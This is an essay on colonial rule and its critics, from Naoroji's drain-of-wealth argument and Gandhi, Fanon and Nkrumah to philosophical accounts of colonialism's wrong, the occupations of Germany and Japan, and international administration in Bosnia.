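Naoroji's *The Benefits of British Rule* (1871) is a list of credits and debits. He credited the British with ending the burning of widows, bringing Western education, keeping the peace and allowing a free press. He also wrote that India could recover only in British hands. But he charged them with breaking their pledges to give Indians a fair share in governing and with taking the country's wealth. He reported that Indians called the system a "knife of sugar", smooth and sweet but still a knife.

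Queen Victoria's proclamation of 1858, the best-known British pledge to Indians, promised to open government posts to qualified subjects of any race or creed. Naoroji called British rule "un-British" because it broke such promises, and used the word in the title of his collected writings, *Poverty and Un-British Rule in India* (1901).

By the "drain of wealth", he meant what India sent to Britain each year without getting anything back. Indian taxes paid for officials' pensions in England, interest on loans and the London office that supervised India. British officials and merchants also sent home their savings and profits. His estimates rose over the years:

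| Date | Naoroji's estimate of the drain |
|---|---|
| 1871 | Over £12 million a year, and over £500 million in total up to then |
| 1893 | About £20 million a year, which he called a low figure |
| 1901 | £30 million a year |

Patel (2022) reports in *Dadabhai Naoroji* that Naoroji thought the loss was as much as a quarter of India's tax revenue. Naoroji also made the first estimate of Indian income per head, £2 a year, and calculated that the government spent more than this on keeping a prisoner.

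In a speech to the Commons in 1893, reprinted as *Comments on East India Revenue Accounts*, Dadabhai Naoroji answered the claim that a Mughal emperor would have taxed Indians for the same wars. The emperor's soldiers would have spent their pay in India, he said, while British soldiers and officials took much of theirs out of the country. He also pointed out that British taxpayers had paid £100,000 for the Colonial Office building, while Indians had paid nearly £500,000 for the India Office in London.

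These arguments attack the conditions of improvement and accountability. Naoroji also attacked the condition of incapacity in the same speech. He argued that British officials held the senior posts for twenty or forty years and took their experience home when they retired. Indians had no chance to practise governing, so, he said, "our capacity is stunted", and the British then told them they were incapable. If he was right, British rule caused the shortage of experienced Indian administrators, so the shortage could not justify that rule.

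Naoroji did not extend the argument to everyone. He told the Commons that Indians were not like "the savage Africans, whom we have yet to teach how to value goods". Like Aguinaldo's representative in the Philippines, he disputed his own people's place in the ranking of civilizations but did not challenge the ranking itself.

He also moved away from his early trust in Britain. In a letter that Patel prints in *A Nationalist's Letter Box*, he called foreign rule a curse to any country except to the extent that it came close to native rule, though he would still have left Britain a "higher power of control". In 1906, at 81, he told the Indian National Congress that its aim should be swaraj, or self-rule.

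### How historians judge the drain

A reviewer in The Spectator objected in *Mr. Naoroji's "Poverty in India"* (1902) that much of the drain was interest on British money invested in railways and tea gardens. A country that borrows to build a railway gets the railway in return, so the interest isn't simply a loss. The economic historian Tirthankar Roy makes the same objection in *Did the British loot India?* and adds that loans were cheaper in London than in India. He estimates that the government's transfers to Britain rarely exceeded 1 per cent of national income.

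Naoroji's own figures give a larger share. In 1876 he put the population of British India at about 170 million, which at £2 a head gives an income of £340 million. A drain of £12 million would be about 3.5 per cent of that. Much of the difference arises because Naoroji counted private savings and profits as well as government payments.

Roy also doubts that Indians would have invested the money if it had stayed, because he sees no evidence that the princely states systematically invested in growth or human development. Iyer found that princely districts had more schools and roads than British ones decades later, which is evidence against Roy's view.

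Historians have argued about this since the 1960s, as Nogues-Marco (2021) explains in *Measuring Colonial Extraction*. Indian Marxists and nationalists have blamed the drain for famine and poverty. Others have stressed obstacles to growth that existed before the British came, such as poor transport and low farm yields. Irfan Habib, a leading Marxist historian, accused the editor of the standard Cambridge history of leaving colonialism out of a study of a colonial economy.

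Daunton (2023), in *Who Benefited from the British Empire?*, agrees with Naoroji that India paid for British wars elsewhere, including for the 12,000 troops sent to Ethiopia in 1867–68. But he thinks the idea of a simple transfer from one country to the other is too crude, because British interests conflicted with one another. The government in India wanted import duties on cotton cloth for revenue, but manufacturers in Lancashire, whose workers had votes, got them reduced in 1862 and abolished in 1882.

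The drain of wealth to Britain was probably not the main cause of Indian poverty, but Naoroji's charge that Britain treated India unfairly is better supported than his estimates of the sums involved. A royal commission on which he sat found in 1900 that India had paid too much towards imperial expenses. If Britain ruled as India's guardian, it would be at fault for overcharging India even if the charges did little to make the country poor.

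### Gandhi on self-rule

Mohandas Gandhi, then a lawyer in South Africa, wrote *Hind Swaraj* in ten days in November 1909, on a ship from England. He published it in English the next year as *Indian Home Rule*. It is a dialogue between an editor, who speaks for Gandhi, and an impatient reader who wants India to have an army and navy like Japan's. In a passage quoted on UCLA's *Hind Swaraj* page, the editor replies that the reader wants "English rule without the Englishman" and "the tiger's nature, but not the tiger".

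Naoroji had complained that Britain kept India from becoming prosperous and modern. Gandhi rejected the idea that machines, railways and law courts made a people more advanced. Herder had denied that all peoples could be judged by European manners, but Gandhi did rank peoples, using his own definition of civilization as conduct that shows people their duty. By that measure he placed India above Britain and left the British with little to teach.

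Gandhi also thought people had to achieve self-rule for themselves, beginning with control over their own desires. "What others get for me is not Home Rule but foreign rule", he wrote. John Stuart Mill had similarly argued that freedom given by foreigners would not last, but he still wanted a foreign despot to prepare some peoples for it. Gandhi saw no role for such a despot. In his view, a British government could stop ruling India, but it could not grant self-rule to Indians as a reward for passing its test.

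According to Rothermund, in *Gandhi's Hind Swaraj as a Political Manifesto*, Gandhi held that the British had not conquered India, but that Indians had given it to them and kept them there by cooperating. People cooperate with a government for many reasons, including wages and fear of prison, so their cooperation does not prove consent, as a defender of empire might claim. Gandhi wanted to persuade Indians to stop cooperating. In 1930 he led a march to the sea to break the government's monopoly on salt, and the authorities jailed tens of thousands of people in the campaign that followed. After that, the British could hardly claim that most Indians silently agreed to their rule.

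Gandhi's case against modern life is weaker. He blamed railways for making famine more frequent, but Donaldson's research suggests the railways raised farm incomes. B. R. Ambedkar, who belonged to a caste that other Hindus treated as untouchable, rejected the admiration for traditional villages that Gandhi had encouraged. In 1948 he told the assembly writing India's constitution that the village was "a sink of localism, a den of ignorance". A reader can agree with Ambedkar and still accept Gandhi's claim that nobody can confer self-rule on someone else.

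### What colonial rule does to rulers and ruled

Aimé Césaire, a poet who represented Martinique in the French parliament, argued in *Discourse on Colonialism* (1950) that colonial rule brutalized the colonizer and taught him to treat people as things. He quoted French officers on the conquest of Algeria, including Saint-Arnaud, the future war minister, who described burning and plundering the country. Césaire thought Europeans had excused such conduct for so long that they did not recognize it in Nazism until the Nazis turned it on other Europeans.

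This undermines the condition of accountability as Mill understood it. Mill admitted that in India everything depended on the character of the officials, because the people they governed could not dismiss them. If despotic power spoils that character, this remaining safeguard weakens the longer foreign rule lasts. Naoroji had made a similar point in his 1901 book, which Daunton quotes, writing that England was training a body of Englishmen "accustomed to despotism".

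Césaire's argument only partly explains Nazism. Britain and France had much larger empires than Germany but did not become fascist states before the war. His narrower claim, that Europeans condoned abroad what they would have condemned at home, fits the evidence from Algeria and the Philippines well.

Aimé Césaire denied that foreign rule was necessary for progress. In a passage of his *Discourse on Colonialism* reprinted in *Between Colonizer and Colonized*, he argued that Africans and Asians were demanding schools, ports and roads while Europeans refused to provide them. He cited Japan as proof that a country could adopt European technology without being occupied. In another passage of the *Discourse*, reprinted as *Another Europeanisation*, he denied being an enemy of Europe or wanting to return to the past, which sets him apart from Gandhi.

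Césaire had also asked France to keep its promises. In 1946 he sponsored the law that turned Martinique from a colony into a French department, whose people were supposed to have the same rights as people in France. Equal wages and benefits came slowly, and he wrote the *Discourse* during those years of disappointment.

The psychiatrist Frantz Fanon, also from Martinique, studied how colonial rule affected the colonized. In *Black Skin, White Masks* (1952), he described black schoolchildren in the Caribbean reciting lessons about "our ancestors, the Gauls" and identifying with the white explorers in adventure stories. He also recounted how, later, in France, a small white boy pointed at him and told his mother he was frightened. Fanon argued that people who grow up under colonial rule learn to see themselves through the eyes of those who look down on them.

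Fanon was partly answering Octave Mannoni, a French writer who had worked in Madagascar. Mannoni claimed that the Malagasy had needed to depend on others even before colonization, and that colonized peoples had unconsciously wanted Europeans to come. This would have given defenders of empire both evidence that colonized peoples could not govern themselves and a substitute for their consent. Mannoni supported his theory with dreams in which Malagasy people were chased by bulls or black soldiers. Fanon replied that the French army had used Senegalese troops to crush a revolt in Madagascar in 1947, so the dreamers had real soldiers to fear.

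Fanon's evidence came mostly from his own life, novels and a small number of patients, so it cannot show how common feelings of inferiority were among colonized people. He later qualified this account, writing in *The Wretched of the Earth* (1961) that the colonized man is treated as inferior but is "not convinced of his inferiority". His reply to Mannoni depends only on the more modest claim that conquest may have caused the dependence observed after it.

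### Fanon and Arendt on violence

Fanon took charge of a ward at a psychiatric hospital in Blida, Algeria, in 1953. He resigned in 1956, joined the movement fighting for independence, and finished *The Wretched of the Earth* while dying of leukaemia.

In *Concerning Violence*, the first chapter of *The Wretched of the Earth*, Frantz Fanon wrote that decolonization "is always a violent phenomenon" because it replaces one group of people with another throughout society. He thought colonial governments ruled by force and would yield only to greater force. He called violence "a cleansing force" that rids colonized individuals of despair and feelings of inferiority. He also expected armed struggle to unite a people and make them harder for their own leaders to deceive.

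Later chapters are much less confident about violence. Fanon warned that hatred alone could not sustain a war of liberation, and his case notes include two men who had not found violence cleansing. One, a former fighter whose bomb had killed ten people, suffered insomnia and anxiety every year around the anniversary. The other, a French police officer who tortured prisoners, had begun beating his wife and children, and asked Fanon to help him go on torturing without guilt.

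The political philosopher Hannah Arendt criticized enthusiasm for violence in *Reflections on Violence* (1969). She held that violence is a tool, so it is rational only if it achieves the end that justifies it. Since nobody can foresee the distant effects of an action, Arendt concluded that violence "can remain rational only if it pursues short-term goals". If it were used for distant goals, she argued, the means would overwhelm the end and violence would become a normal part of politics. She accepted that danger creates a strong feeling of brotherhood among fighters, but thought it too short-lived to support a political community.

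History News Network notes that Arendt argued at length with the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre's preface to *The Wretched of the Earth* but mostly ignored Fanon's text. Sartre had written that killing a European leaves one man dead and another free, which goes further than anything in Fanon's case notes. Arendt conceded in a note to her book that Fanon had more doubts about violence than his admirers did. She wasn't a pacifist herself, and Bernstein recalls in *Violence* that in 1941 she called for a Jewish army to fight Hitler.

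Algeria's history supports her on the long-term effects. Armed struggle did not enable Algerians to resist their own leaders, since the army decided who took power at independence in 1962 and openly seized power itself in 1965. Her argument also counts against Mill, who thought that fighting for freedom made a people fit to keep it. But she did not show that Algerians had a peaceful alternative. French officials had rigged the elections to the Algerian assembly in 1948, six years before the war began.

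Fanon's claim that decolonization is always violent is true only if "violent" is read very broadly. Ghana became independent in 1957 without a war. Fanon would have replied that colonial governments negotiated in places like Ghana because they had seen the French lose to Vietnamese forces at Dien Bien Phu. That may explain some of their haste, but it is hard to prove.

### Control after independence

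Kwame Nkrumah led Ghana to independence and became its first president. In *Neo-Colonialism, the Last Stage of Imperialism* (1965), he argued that a state could have a flag and a seat in the United Nations while outsiders directed its economy and therefore its policy. They could do this through loans, conditional aid, control of the currency, or the prices paid for its main exports. Much of the book traces the mining companies that operated in Africa and the banks and directors that connected them.

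Nkrumah thought foreign control that continued after independence was worse than open colonial rule in one respect. A colonial government at least had to explain its actions to its own parliament, while a foreign company or lender had "power without responsibility". His argument challenges the defence of imperial rule on the condition that it ends, because a ruler that gives up its offices but keeps control has not really left. The trade agreement that the United States obtained from the newly independent Philippines is a good example.

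Nkrumah's charge of neo-colonialism is hard to limit, because any poor country that borrows money accepts some conditions, and its government may have chosen the loan freely. The charge is strongest where a government had no realistic way to refuse. His remedy was a union of African states large enough to bargain.

The political theorist Adom Getachew places him in a wider movement in *Worldmaking after Empire* (2019). She studies black English-speaking thinkers and politicians, including Nkrumah, Julius Nyerere of Tanzania and Michael Manley of Jamaica. In a line that Pincus quotes in *The Long Dialogue between Worldmaking and Empire*, she writes that they saw empire as "domination that exceeded the bilateral relations of colonizer and colonized". People are dominated when they are subject to someone else's power and cannot control it, even if it is used kindly. If the way the world was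 organized put whole peoples in that position, removing one governor would not free them.

Getachew describes three attempts to change that organization. Anticolonial leaders established self-determination as a right in United Nations Resolution 1514. They tried to combine small states into federations in West Africa and the Caribbean, but members were reluctant to give up their new powers, and the West Indies Federation broke up in 1962. In 1974 they got the General Assembly to call for a New International Economic Order, with fairer prices for raw materials and more control over foreign companies, but rich countries never put it into practice.

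On this reading, the anticolonial leaders took the liberal idea that nobody should live at another's mercy and applied it to relations between states, which European liberals had seldom done. In doing so, they went beyond asking Europe to keep its promises, without rejecting those promises. However, freedom from foreign control does not stop a state from dominating its own people.

### When independent governments became oppressive

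In 1958 Ghana's parliament allowed Nkrumah's government to imprison people for up to five years without trial. A referendum in 1964 made Ghana a one-party state, with an official vote of more than 99 per cent in favour. J. B. Danquah, a leader of the independence movement who had run against Nkrumah for president, died in prison in 1965. The army and police overthrew Nkrumah in 1966.

Other countries fared far worse. In Equatorial Guinea, which became independent from Spain in 1968, President Francisco Macías Nguema killed thousands of people, and perhaps a third of the population fled. Most Equatorial Guineans had been safer in the last years of Spanish rule. Defenders of empire see such cases as proof that colonial powers left too early.

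Fanon had predicted much of this in 1961, in the chapter "The Pitfalls of National Consciousness". He expected the educated middle class to take over the Europeans' jobs and houses, act as agents for foreign companies, and describe its advancement as the nation's. A popular leader would protect this class by reminding the people of the struggle for independence, while a single party kept the people quiet.

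Fanon agreed with defenders of delay that many of the new leaders were unprepared, but he disagreed about the remedy. He thought colonial rule had formed this class and cut it off from the rest of the population, so a few more decades of the same rule would have trained more people like them. He wanted ordinary people to take part in decisions, even if that was less efficient. If building a bridge taught nothing to those who worked on it, he wrote, people should go on swimming across the river or taking a boat.

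He offered little evidence that a party could teach people in this way without controlling them, and the governments that tried it often became dictatorships. His warning still weakens the case for longer colonial rule, because that case depends on the colonial power having taught better habits. In the Gold Coast, as Ghana was then called, the British governor detained both Danquah and Nkrumah without trial after riots in 1948. Nkrumah was responsible for later detaining Danquah without trial, but the colonial government had already used the same method against both men.

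A dictatorship after independence shows that people needed protection from their government, not that they needed the former colonial power to govern them. Idi Amin's government in Uganda had killed at least tens of thousands of Ugandans by 1978, when he sent his army into Tanzania. Nyerere's forces drove it back and overthrew him. The last Tanzanian troops left Uganda in 1981.

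## Whether good government by outsiders is still a wrong

Suppose the Tanzanians had stayed in Uganda after 1981 and governed it well. Their judges are honest, fewer children die, newspapers can print what they like, and nobody goes to prison for telling them to leave. In free opinion polls, most Ugandans say they want the Tanzanians to leave.

If these Ugandans still have a complaint, then consent matters for its own sake, and a defender of empire cannot simply drop it from the six conditions. If they have none, the case against empire depends on how badly empires governed, and an empire that governed well enough would be acceptable.

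Philosophers often use a simpler example. Valentini, in *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism* (2015), imagines that Sweden takes over Canada without violence and governs it reasonably justly. Canadians keep their civil liberties and social services. They have the same political rights as Swedes in the new joint state, but nobody asked them whether they wanted to join it.

### Judging a government by its results

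On the instrumental view, a government's right to rule depends on what it does for people. *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (Stilz 2015) summarizes a version that the philosopher Allen Buchanan defended in 2004. In this version, a state may rule if it does a credible job of protecting basic rights, such as life, subsistence and freedom from persecution, by means that respect those rights. A people can claim independence only if its government persists in serious injustice, so the Ugandans in the example could not claim it.

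The best argument for the instrumental view, which judges a government by how well it protects people's rights, is that only individuals can starve or suffer torture. A Ugandan who would accept worse government from her own countrymen is also choosing for her neighbours, including minorities whom a local government might persecute. The Assyrians of Iraq gained nothing from living under an independent state whose army killed them. Most colonial governments were also wrong on this view, because they protected rights badly.

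It can even explain why the Swedish takeover seems wrong. Valentini suggests that real takeovers are so likely to be violent and predatory that a complete ban is the best policy, and that our feelings about real cases mislead us about an imaginary one. Unwanted rulers also tend to become repressive. If Ugandans stopped paying their taxes, for example, the Tanzanians would have to use force or leave.

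Stilz objects that the instrumental view does not distinguish between a domestic and a foreign government that protect rights equally well. She quotes a French critic of forced labour who wrote in 1934 that he wanted to purify colonization precisely because he accepted its justice in general. If reformers like him had succeeded, an instrumentalist would have had nothing left to criticize. Some instrumentalists would accept that conclusion. Their opponents have to show that people have an interest in governing themselves apart from the benefits it brings.

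### Terms that nobody agreed to

Ypi argues in *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013) that colonialism wrongs people by placing them in a political association that denies them equal and reciprocal terms. The inequality can lie in how the association begins or in how it runs. If Sweden imposed a union on Canada and then gave Canadians an equal vote, the union would still have begun on unequal terms.

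She compares this to forced marriage. Parents make their daughter marry a drunken bully, realize their mistake, end the marriage and then force her to marry a kinder man. The second husband is better, but the daughter has again had no say. On this reasoning, Idi Amin's crimes would not have given a foreign government the right to keep Uganda.

Ypi does not base her argument on rights to land, because European writers had used theories of such rights to defend colonization. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel held that hunters and herders occupied more land than they needed and could not complain if others took some. Ypi thinks that peoples have a duty to associate with newcomers on fair terms, but that newcomers may not force them to. The agreement must also be honest. In the English text of the Treaty of Waitangi, which Britain made with Māori chiefs in 1840, the chiefs gave up sovereignty.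 In the Māori text they gave up "the government over their land" but kept the "unqualified exercise of their chieftainship".

Valentini replies that it is unclear who has to consent. If every individual must consent, Sweden also wrongs its own citizens, since most never agreed to its rule and a few anarchists reject it. If the people must consent as a group, a tyrannical state could veto a takeover its subjects would welcome. Valentini thinks groups matter morally only because they serve the legitimate interests of individuals, and a tyrant's officials have no legitimate interest in keeping their state.

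She concludes that colonialism involves no procedural wrong of its own, though she condemns its racism, violence and exploitation. She allows that taking over a reasonably just country may wrong its people, perhaps by disrespecting their way of making decisions, as jumping a queue is disrespectful where queuing is the custom. But she argues that many colonized societies were probably not reasonably just.

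As Valentini says, that was equally true of the colonizers. In 1757 British merchants traded in slaves and few Britons could vote, so by this standard Britain was as open to a takeover as Bengal. Her argument doesn't rule out foreign rule that would make either society more just, but it doesn't support conquest by a government that would fail to do so.

Van Wietmarschen (2018), in *The Colonized and the Wrong of Colonialism*, rejects the choice between saying that colonialism wrongs individuals and saying that it wrongs the group. Renzo (2019), in *Why Colonialism is Wrong*, answers that it wrongs both, because individuals have an interest in making decisions together.

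### A people's claim to its own institutions

Stilz asks us to imagine that France had annexed Libya in 2011, after the dictator Muammar Qaddafi fell, and given every Libyan full French rights. In this example, France first held a referendum across both countries, and the French majority voted for the union. The roughly six million Libyans could vote, but they had no separate say from the French. An individual right to vote therefore cannot explain what was wrong with the annexation, because it does not settle which people should vote together.

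Stilz argues that people are "makers" of their institutions as well as "takers" who benefit from them. Citizens keep a state going by obeying its laws, paying taxes and cooperating with its officials. If they value doing this together, the state is partly their own work, and they lose something when an equally just foreign government replaces it. Gandhi had similarly denied that anyone could give self-rule to someone else.

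Stilz holds that a state rules legitimately if it protects basic rights and most of its people affirm their cooperation within it. Approval that results from fear or indoctrination doesn't count, so she would ask how free Macaulay's pupils were to disagree before accepting their approval.

Stilz's account depends heavily on what people feel. Albert Einstein reportedly said that he regarded his allegiance to a government as a business matter, like his relationship with a life insurance company. Stilz concedes that a people who mostly felt that way would have a much weaker objection to foreign rule. She also thinks a conquered people can come to accept the conqueror's state. Her example is Hawaii, where American planters overthrew the queen in 1893 and about 93 per cent of voters approved statehood in 1959 (Stilz gives 1954). The vote is weaker evidence of acceptance than it looks, because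 the ballot did not offer independence and Native Hawaiians were by then a minority.

Stilz puts basic rights first when they conflict with a people's wishes. If a people cannot yet run institutions that protect those rights, she allows that foreign rule may be "provisionally legitimate". Paternalists also appealed to incapacity, but Stilz says the colonizer should not be the one to judge it. Ideally an impartial international body would make that judgment and run any transitional government, which should end as soon as possible.

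Altman and Wellman, in *A Liberal Theory of International Justice* (2009), give a right of self-determination to any state that adequately protects its people's human rights and respects everyone else's. The right belongs to the group and cannot be broken down into rights of its members. Sweden would violate it by taking over Canada, regardless of how Canadians felt about their state. A people living under an abusive government would have less protection against a takeover.

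Renzo compares a people to a couple deciding how to raise their children. An outsider who overrules them wrongs both parents, even if he imposes what one of them wanted. Renzo also distinguishes annexation from colonial rule. In his example of annexation, Sweden absorbs Canada, and the Canadians can no longer act as a separate group, like a person in a coma. In his example of colonial rule, the Tanzanians govern Uganda, and the Ugandans still act as a group but under another's direction, like a person under hypnosis. Replacing a local dictator would not excuse the Tanzanians, because a hypnotist who takes over another hypnotist's victim still wrongs the victim.

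In *The Fundamental Wrong of Colonialism*, Agrawal and Buchanan (2025) argue that colonizers' fundamental wrong was to regard the colonized, like minors, as incapable of managing their own affairs, and that this made the other wrongs easier to commit. That fits Kipling and Beveridge well, but Sweden could seize Canada without thinking Canadians incapable of managing their own affairs. A reply, *What Is (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism* (2026), points out that Ypi, Stilz and Renzo were asking a separate question, about what makes colonialism wrong in itself.

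### Uncontrolled power

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) revived another answer from the republican tradition of ancient Rome. On his account, a slave whose master never interferes with him is still unfree, because the master could change his mind at any time. The slave has to study his master's moods and stay in his favour. The anticolonial thinkers Getachew studies saw this kind of domination in relations between peoples.

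The Ugandans in the example are in the slave's position, since the newspapers stay open only as long as the Tanzanian governor wishes. A republican does not need to know whether the Ugandans like the governor, because even a popular despot dominates his subjects. By the same argument, the good character of officials, which Mill relied on in India, is not enough.

Domination explains less of what is wrong in the Canadian case. Canadians outnumber Swedes by about four to one, so they could soon vote themselves out of the union. The takeover used uncontrolled power, but the government that followed would be as accountable to Canadians as most governments are to their citizens. Stilz's argument better explains the complaint of the Libyans, who could never outvote the French.

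These arguments make it hard to drop consent from the list, because they identify a loss that good administration does not repair. They do not show that this loss always outweighs everything else. Stilz herself gives less weight to the claims of a people whose rulers treat it justly and let it vote.

### The occupations of Germany and Japan

Many people who condemn colonialism think the Allies were right to occupy Germany and Japan in 1945, although neither people had chosen foreign rule. In Japan, American officials drafted a new constitution in about a week in February 1946, and the Japanese parliament passed it with some changes. The occupations that followed the war differed greatly:

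| Territory | Foreign government | Local share in power | Later response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Germany | 1945–49, with some powers kept until 1955 | Elected local councils from 1946; German politicians wrote the 1949 constitution | Germans kept the constitution and extended it to the east in 1990 |
| Eastern Germany | Soviet military government, 1945–49, then a state that relied on Soviet troops | Communists controlled the government | A rising in 1953; a vote in 1990 for parties that wanted unification |
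| Japan's main islands | 1945–52 | A Japanese cabinet and parliament, under American orders | Voters kept the 1947 constitution |
| Okinawa, Japan | 1945–72 | An elected legislature from 1952, whose laws American officials could veto | A mass campaign for return to Japanese rule |

German and Japanese aggression gave the Allies a reason to invade, disarm both countries and remove their governments. But this argument from self-defence applied to all four territories, so it cannot explain why the first and third occupations have a much better reputation than the others. It also did not justify everything the occupiers did. In the 1950s American forces took Okinawan farmland for bases, long after Japan had stopped being a threat.

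The length of the occupation matters more when comparing Okinawa with the rest of Japan. In the Potsdam Declaration of July 1945, the Allies promised to withdraw once the Japanese had set up a peaceful and responsible government by their "freely expressed will". The test was vague, and the Allies themselves judged whether Japan had met it. But they ended the occupation of the main islands in under seven years, though American troops stayed on under a treaty.

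Both countries also had experienced officials, political parties and parliamentary traditions. Konrad Adenauer, West Germany's first chancellor, had been mayor of Cologne until the Nazis dismissed him in 1933. The western Allies could therefore hand over power quickly. Because Germans and Japanese already had most of the skills needed to govern themselves, the occupations are a poor precedent for ruling peoples who supposedly lack them.

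West Germans' approval came slowly. In 1951 the Allensbach polling institute asked them when in the century their country had been best off. About 42 per cent chose 1933 to 1939, and 2 per cent chose the present. By 1963 more than 60 per cent chose the present. Prosperity must explain part of the change. Nobody could foresee this approval in 1945, so it could not have justified the occupation then. But it is better evidence than the gratitude of colonial subjects, because West Germans were by then free to vote for something else.

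An instrumentalist can judge the occupations by their results, approving of the one in western Germany and condemning the Soviet one. Altman and Wellman can say that neither defeated state had a right of self-determination in 1945. Wellman later argued in *Do Legitimate States Have a Right to Do Wrong* that even a legitimate state is not protected by self-determination when it violates outsiders' rights. Stilz could call the occupations provisionally legitimate, although the victors were hardly impartial. A republican could defend them as a brief way of ending worse domination, if the occupiers handed over control as fast as they safely could.

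Ypi and Renzo have more difficulty with the Allied occupations of Germany and Japan. Ypi's argument implies that the Allies wronged both peoples by imposing terms on them, though she allows that better institutions might outweigh such a wrong. Japan's government kept working under the orders of the American commander, General Douglas MacArthur, an arrangement that closely resembles colonial rule as Renzo describes it. Renzo could answer that outsiders have to respect a group's decisions only if the group is reasonably just, but this would also weaken his protection for colonized peoples who had lived under local tyrants.

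Earlier aggression by the occupied country, a short stay by the occupier and existing institutions provide most of the justification for the two occupations that people accept. Colonial governments could seldom claim any of these. Bengal had not attacked Britain, and the British stayed there for 190 years.

### Setting terms without governing

Suppose a small country sells nine-tenths of its exports to a large neighbour, which could close its market overnight. The neighbour has no officials in the small country and never gives an order, but the small country's ministers consult the neighbour's ambassador before they change a tax.

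Renzo would not call this colonial rule, even if the neighbour made threats. If a robber threatens to kill a clerk's children unless she opens a safe, she still makes the decision herself, under duress. He argues that a state that signs a trade agreement under threat has likewise made its own choice, although the other state may have wronged it. Stilz's view suggests a similar conclusion, since the small country's people still run their own institutions. That would change if the pressure became so great that they could no longer see the results as their own. Altman and Wellman would presumably object if the neighbour interfered in matters that a legitimate state may decide for itself. An instrumentalist would ask whether the arrangement left people's basic rights better or worse protected.

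Ypi thinks that if powerful states use unequal terms to secure advantages for their companies, the difference between them and the British and Dutch East India companies is "only of degree rather than kind". She regards France's continuing influence over its former African colonies as an injustice that independence did not end. But she finds no current colonial injustice in Martinique and Guadeloupe, whose people have full French rights.

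The republican view goes furthest, because it holds that the neighbour dominates the small country even if it never closes its market and means the small country well. The small country is already formally independent, so it needs something else: a treaty that its neighbour cannot cancel alone, a court that can enforce the treaty, or other customers. A republican who doesn't want to call every large economy a tyrant can use the last of these as the test. If the small country could sell its goods elsewhere at a tolerable cost, the neighbour would not dominate it, because its ministers would no longer need to consult the neighbour's ambassador.

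## International administration and liberal empire after the Cold War

After the Soviet Union collapsed, *Toward a Neo-Reaganite Foreign Policy* (Kristol and Kagan, 1996) urged the United States to preserve its "benevolent global hegemony". Within a few years other writers were defending something closer to the old empires, because foreign officials were again governing territories such as Bosnia, Kosovo and East Timor.

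### From hegemony to shared sovereignty

William Kristol and Robert Kagan, both American conservatives, wanted to add $60–80 billion a year to a defence budget of about $260 billion. They also wanted policies that would eventually change the governments of countries such as Iran, Cuba and China, but they did not want Americans to govern anyone. They argued mainly from American security, and connected this to other people's good by claiming that America's moral goals and its national interests are "almost always in harmony".

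The Canadian writer Michael Ignatieff supported American empire, but his *American Empire* contains some evidence against this claim. It recalls that the United States helped topple elected leaders in Iran and Chile when it cared more about stability than democracy. Kristol and Kagan observed that most major powers preferred American leadership to the alternatives, which is evidence that allied governments consented, but not that Iranians or Cubans did.

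Ignatieff's essay appeared in January 2003, two months before the invasion of Iraq. He accepted that every people has a right to rule itself, but thought independence had too often led to tyranny or chaos in former colonies. He therefore defended temporary foreign rule over Bosnians, Kosovars and Afghans, and perhaps Iraqis. He called it "imperialism in a hurry" because the foreign rulers would have to hand over quickly to local leaders, although real power would stay in Washington. He argued that empire had become the last hope for both democracy and stability in Iraq, and based this argument partly on the danger from Iraqi weapons. American inspectors concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. In 2007 Ignatieff wrote that he had been wrong to support the war.

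The British historian Niall Ferguson wanted the Americans to stay much longer. openDemocracy quotes him as writing that "many parts of the world would benefit from a period of American rule". In a talk on his book *Colossus*, Ferguson (2004) counted only three American successes at nation-building: West Germany, Japan and South Korea. He blamed shortages of money, people and patience. He noted that the share of Americans who approved of how the Iraq war was going had fallen from 86 to 35 per cent in twelve months.

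Ferguson saw voters' impatience to bring troops home as a defect, but it is also a good reason to believe a democracy's promise to leave. His examples do not show that staying longer works. South Korea spent most of the four decades after American troops landed in 1945 under authoritarian governments. He praised Britain for keeping troops in Iraq until 1955, but three years later Iraqi officers overthrew the monarchy Britain had installed. Salon's review of *Colossus* (2004) made the more basic objection that he never considered whether other peoples wanted to join his new order.

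In *Neotrusteeship and the Problem of Weak States*, the political scientists Fearon and Laitin (2004) observed that the United Nations had begun about forty-five peacekeeping missions since 1988, compared with thirteen in the previous forty years, and that most of the new ones dealt with civil wars. In several places foreigners had taken over much of the government, an arrangement Fearon and Laitin called neo-trusteeship. It differed from the old empires in that many states and organizations shared power, usually sought a legal mandate, and wanted to leave as soon as possible.

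James Fearon and David Laitin argued mainly that collapsed states harm other countries, although they thought the inhabitants would benefit most from order. Logan and Preble deny in *Fixing failed states* that state failure in general poses a global threat. If they are right, the case for intervening depends much more on whether it helps the people who live there.

Fearon and Laitin doubted that foreign rulers could leave quickly even if they wanted to. A local leader kept in power by foreign troops is safer without a competent police force, because if he builds one, the troops may go home and his rivals may take over the police. To change his incentives, they proposed that the country eventually repay part of the cost of peacekeeping from its taxes. Its leaders would then save money by taking over sooner, and its taxpayers would have a reason to watch how officials spent the money. But they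 admitted that a country without a legitimate government has nobody to agree to the debt. Naoroji had made a similar complaint when Britain charged Indians for wars they had not chosen.

Fearon and Laitin also wanted one strong state with an interest in the region to lead each mission. India's representative at the United Nations objected that such states are often part of the problem. Fearon and Laitin took this danger seriously, and noted that Nigerian peacekeepers had looted Sierra Leone. They proposed a new UN body that could investigate and expose abuses but not prosecute them, because they feared that tougher oversight would make states refuse to send troops.

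Under one proposal, international organizations might oversee places such as Bosnia and Kosovo indefinitely, without ever handing over full sovereignty. An article in the Foreign Service Journal (2006) called "nation-ending" a better name for this.

In *Sharing Sovereignty* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Krasner agreed that the ordinary rules of sovereignty fail in collapsed and badly governed states. He proposed that governments sign agreements allowing outsiders to help run particular institutions, such as a central bank or an oil fund. Chad had already accepted a limited version, promising the World Bank that it would spend most of its oil revenue on needs such as health and schools in return for help with a pipeline. Chad loosened the rules in 2006, and the arrangement ended in 2008 when it repaid the Bank. Krasner's proposal comes closest to satisfying the condition of consent,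 but a government that is free to leave can abandon the reforms, and an authoritarian government's signature does not show that its people agree.

### The High Representative in Bosnia

About 100,000 people died in the Bosnian war of 1992–95. The Dayton agreement ended it by dividing the country into a Serb republic and a federation of Bosniaks and Croats, under a weak central government. It also created the office of High Representative, held by a foreign diplomat, to oversee the civilian side of the peace. According to *Travails of the European Raj* (Knaus and Martin 2003), he could not impose anything at first. Wartime leaders blocked the new institutions and stopped refugees from going home.

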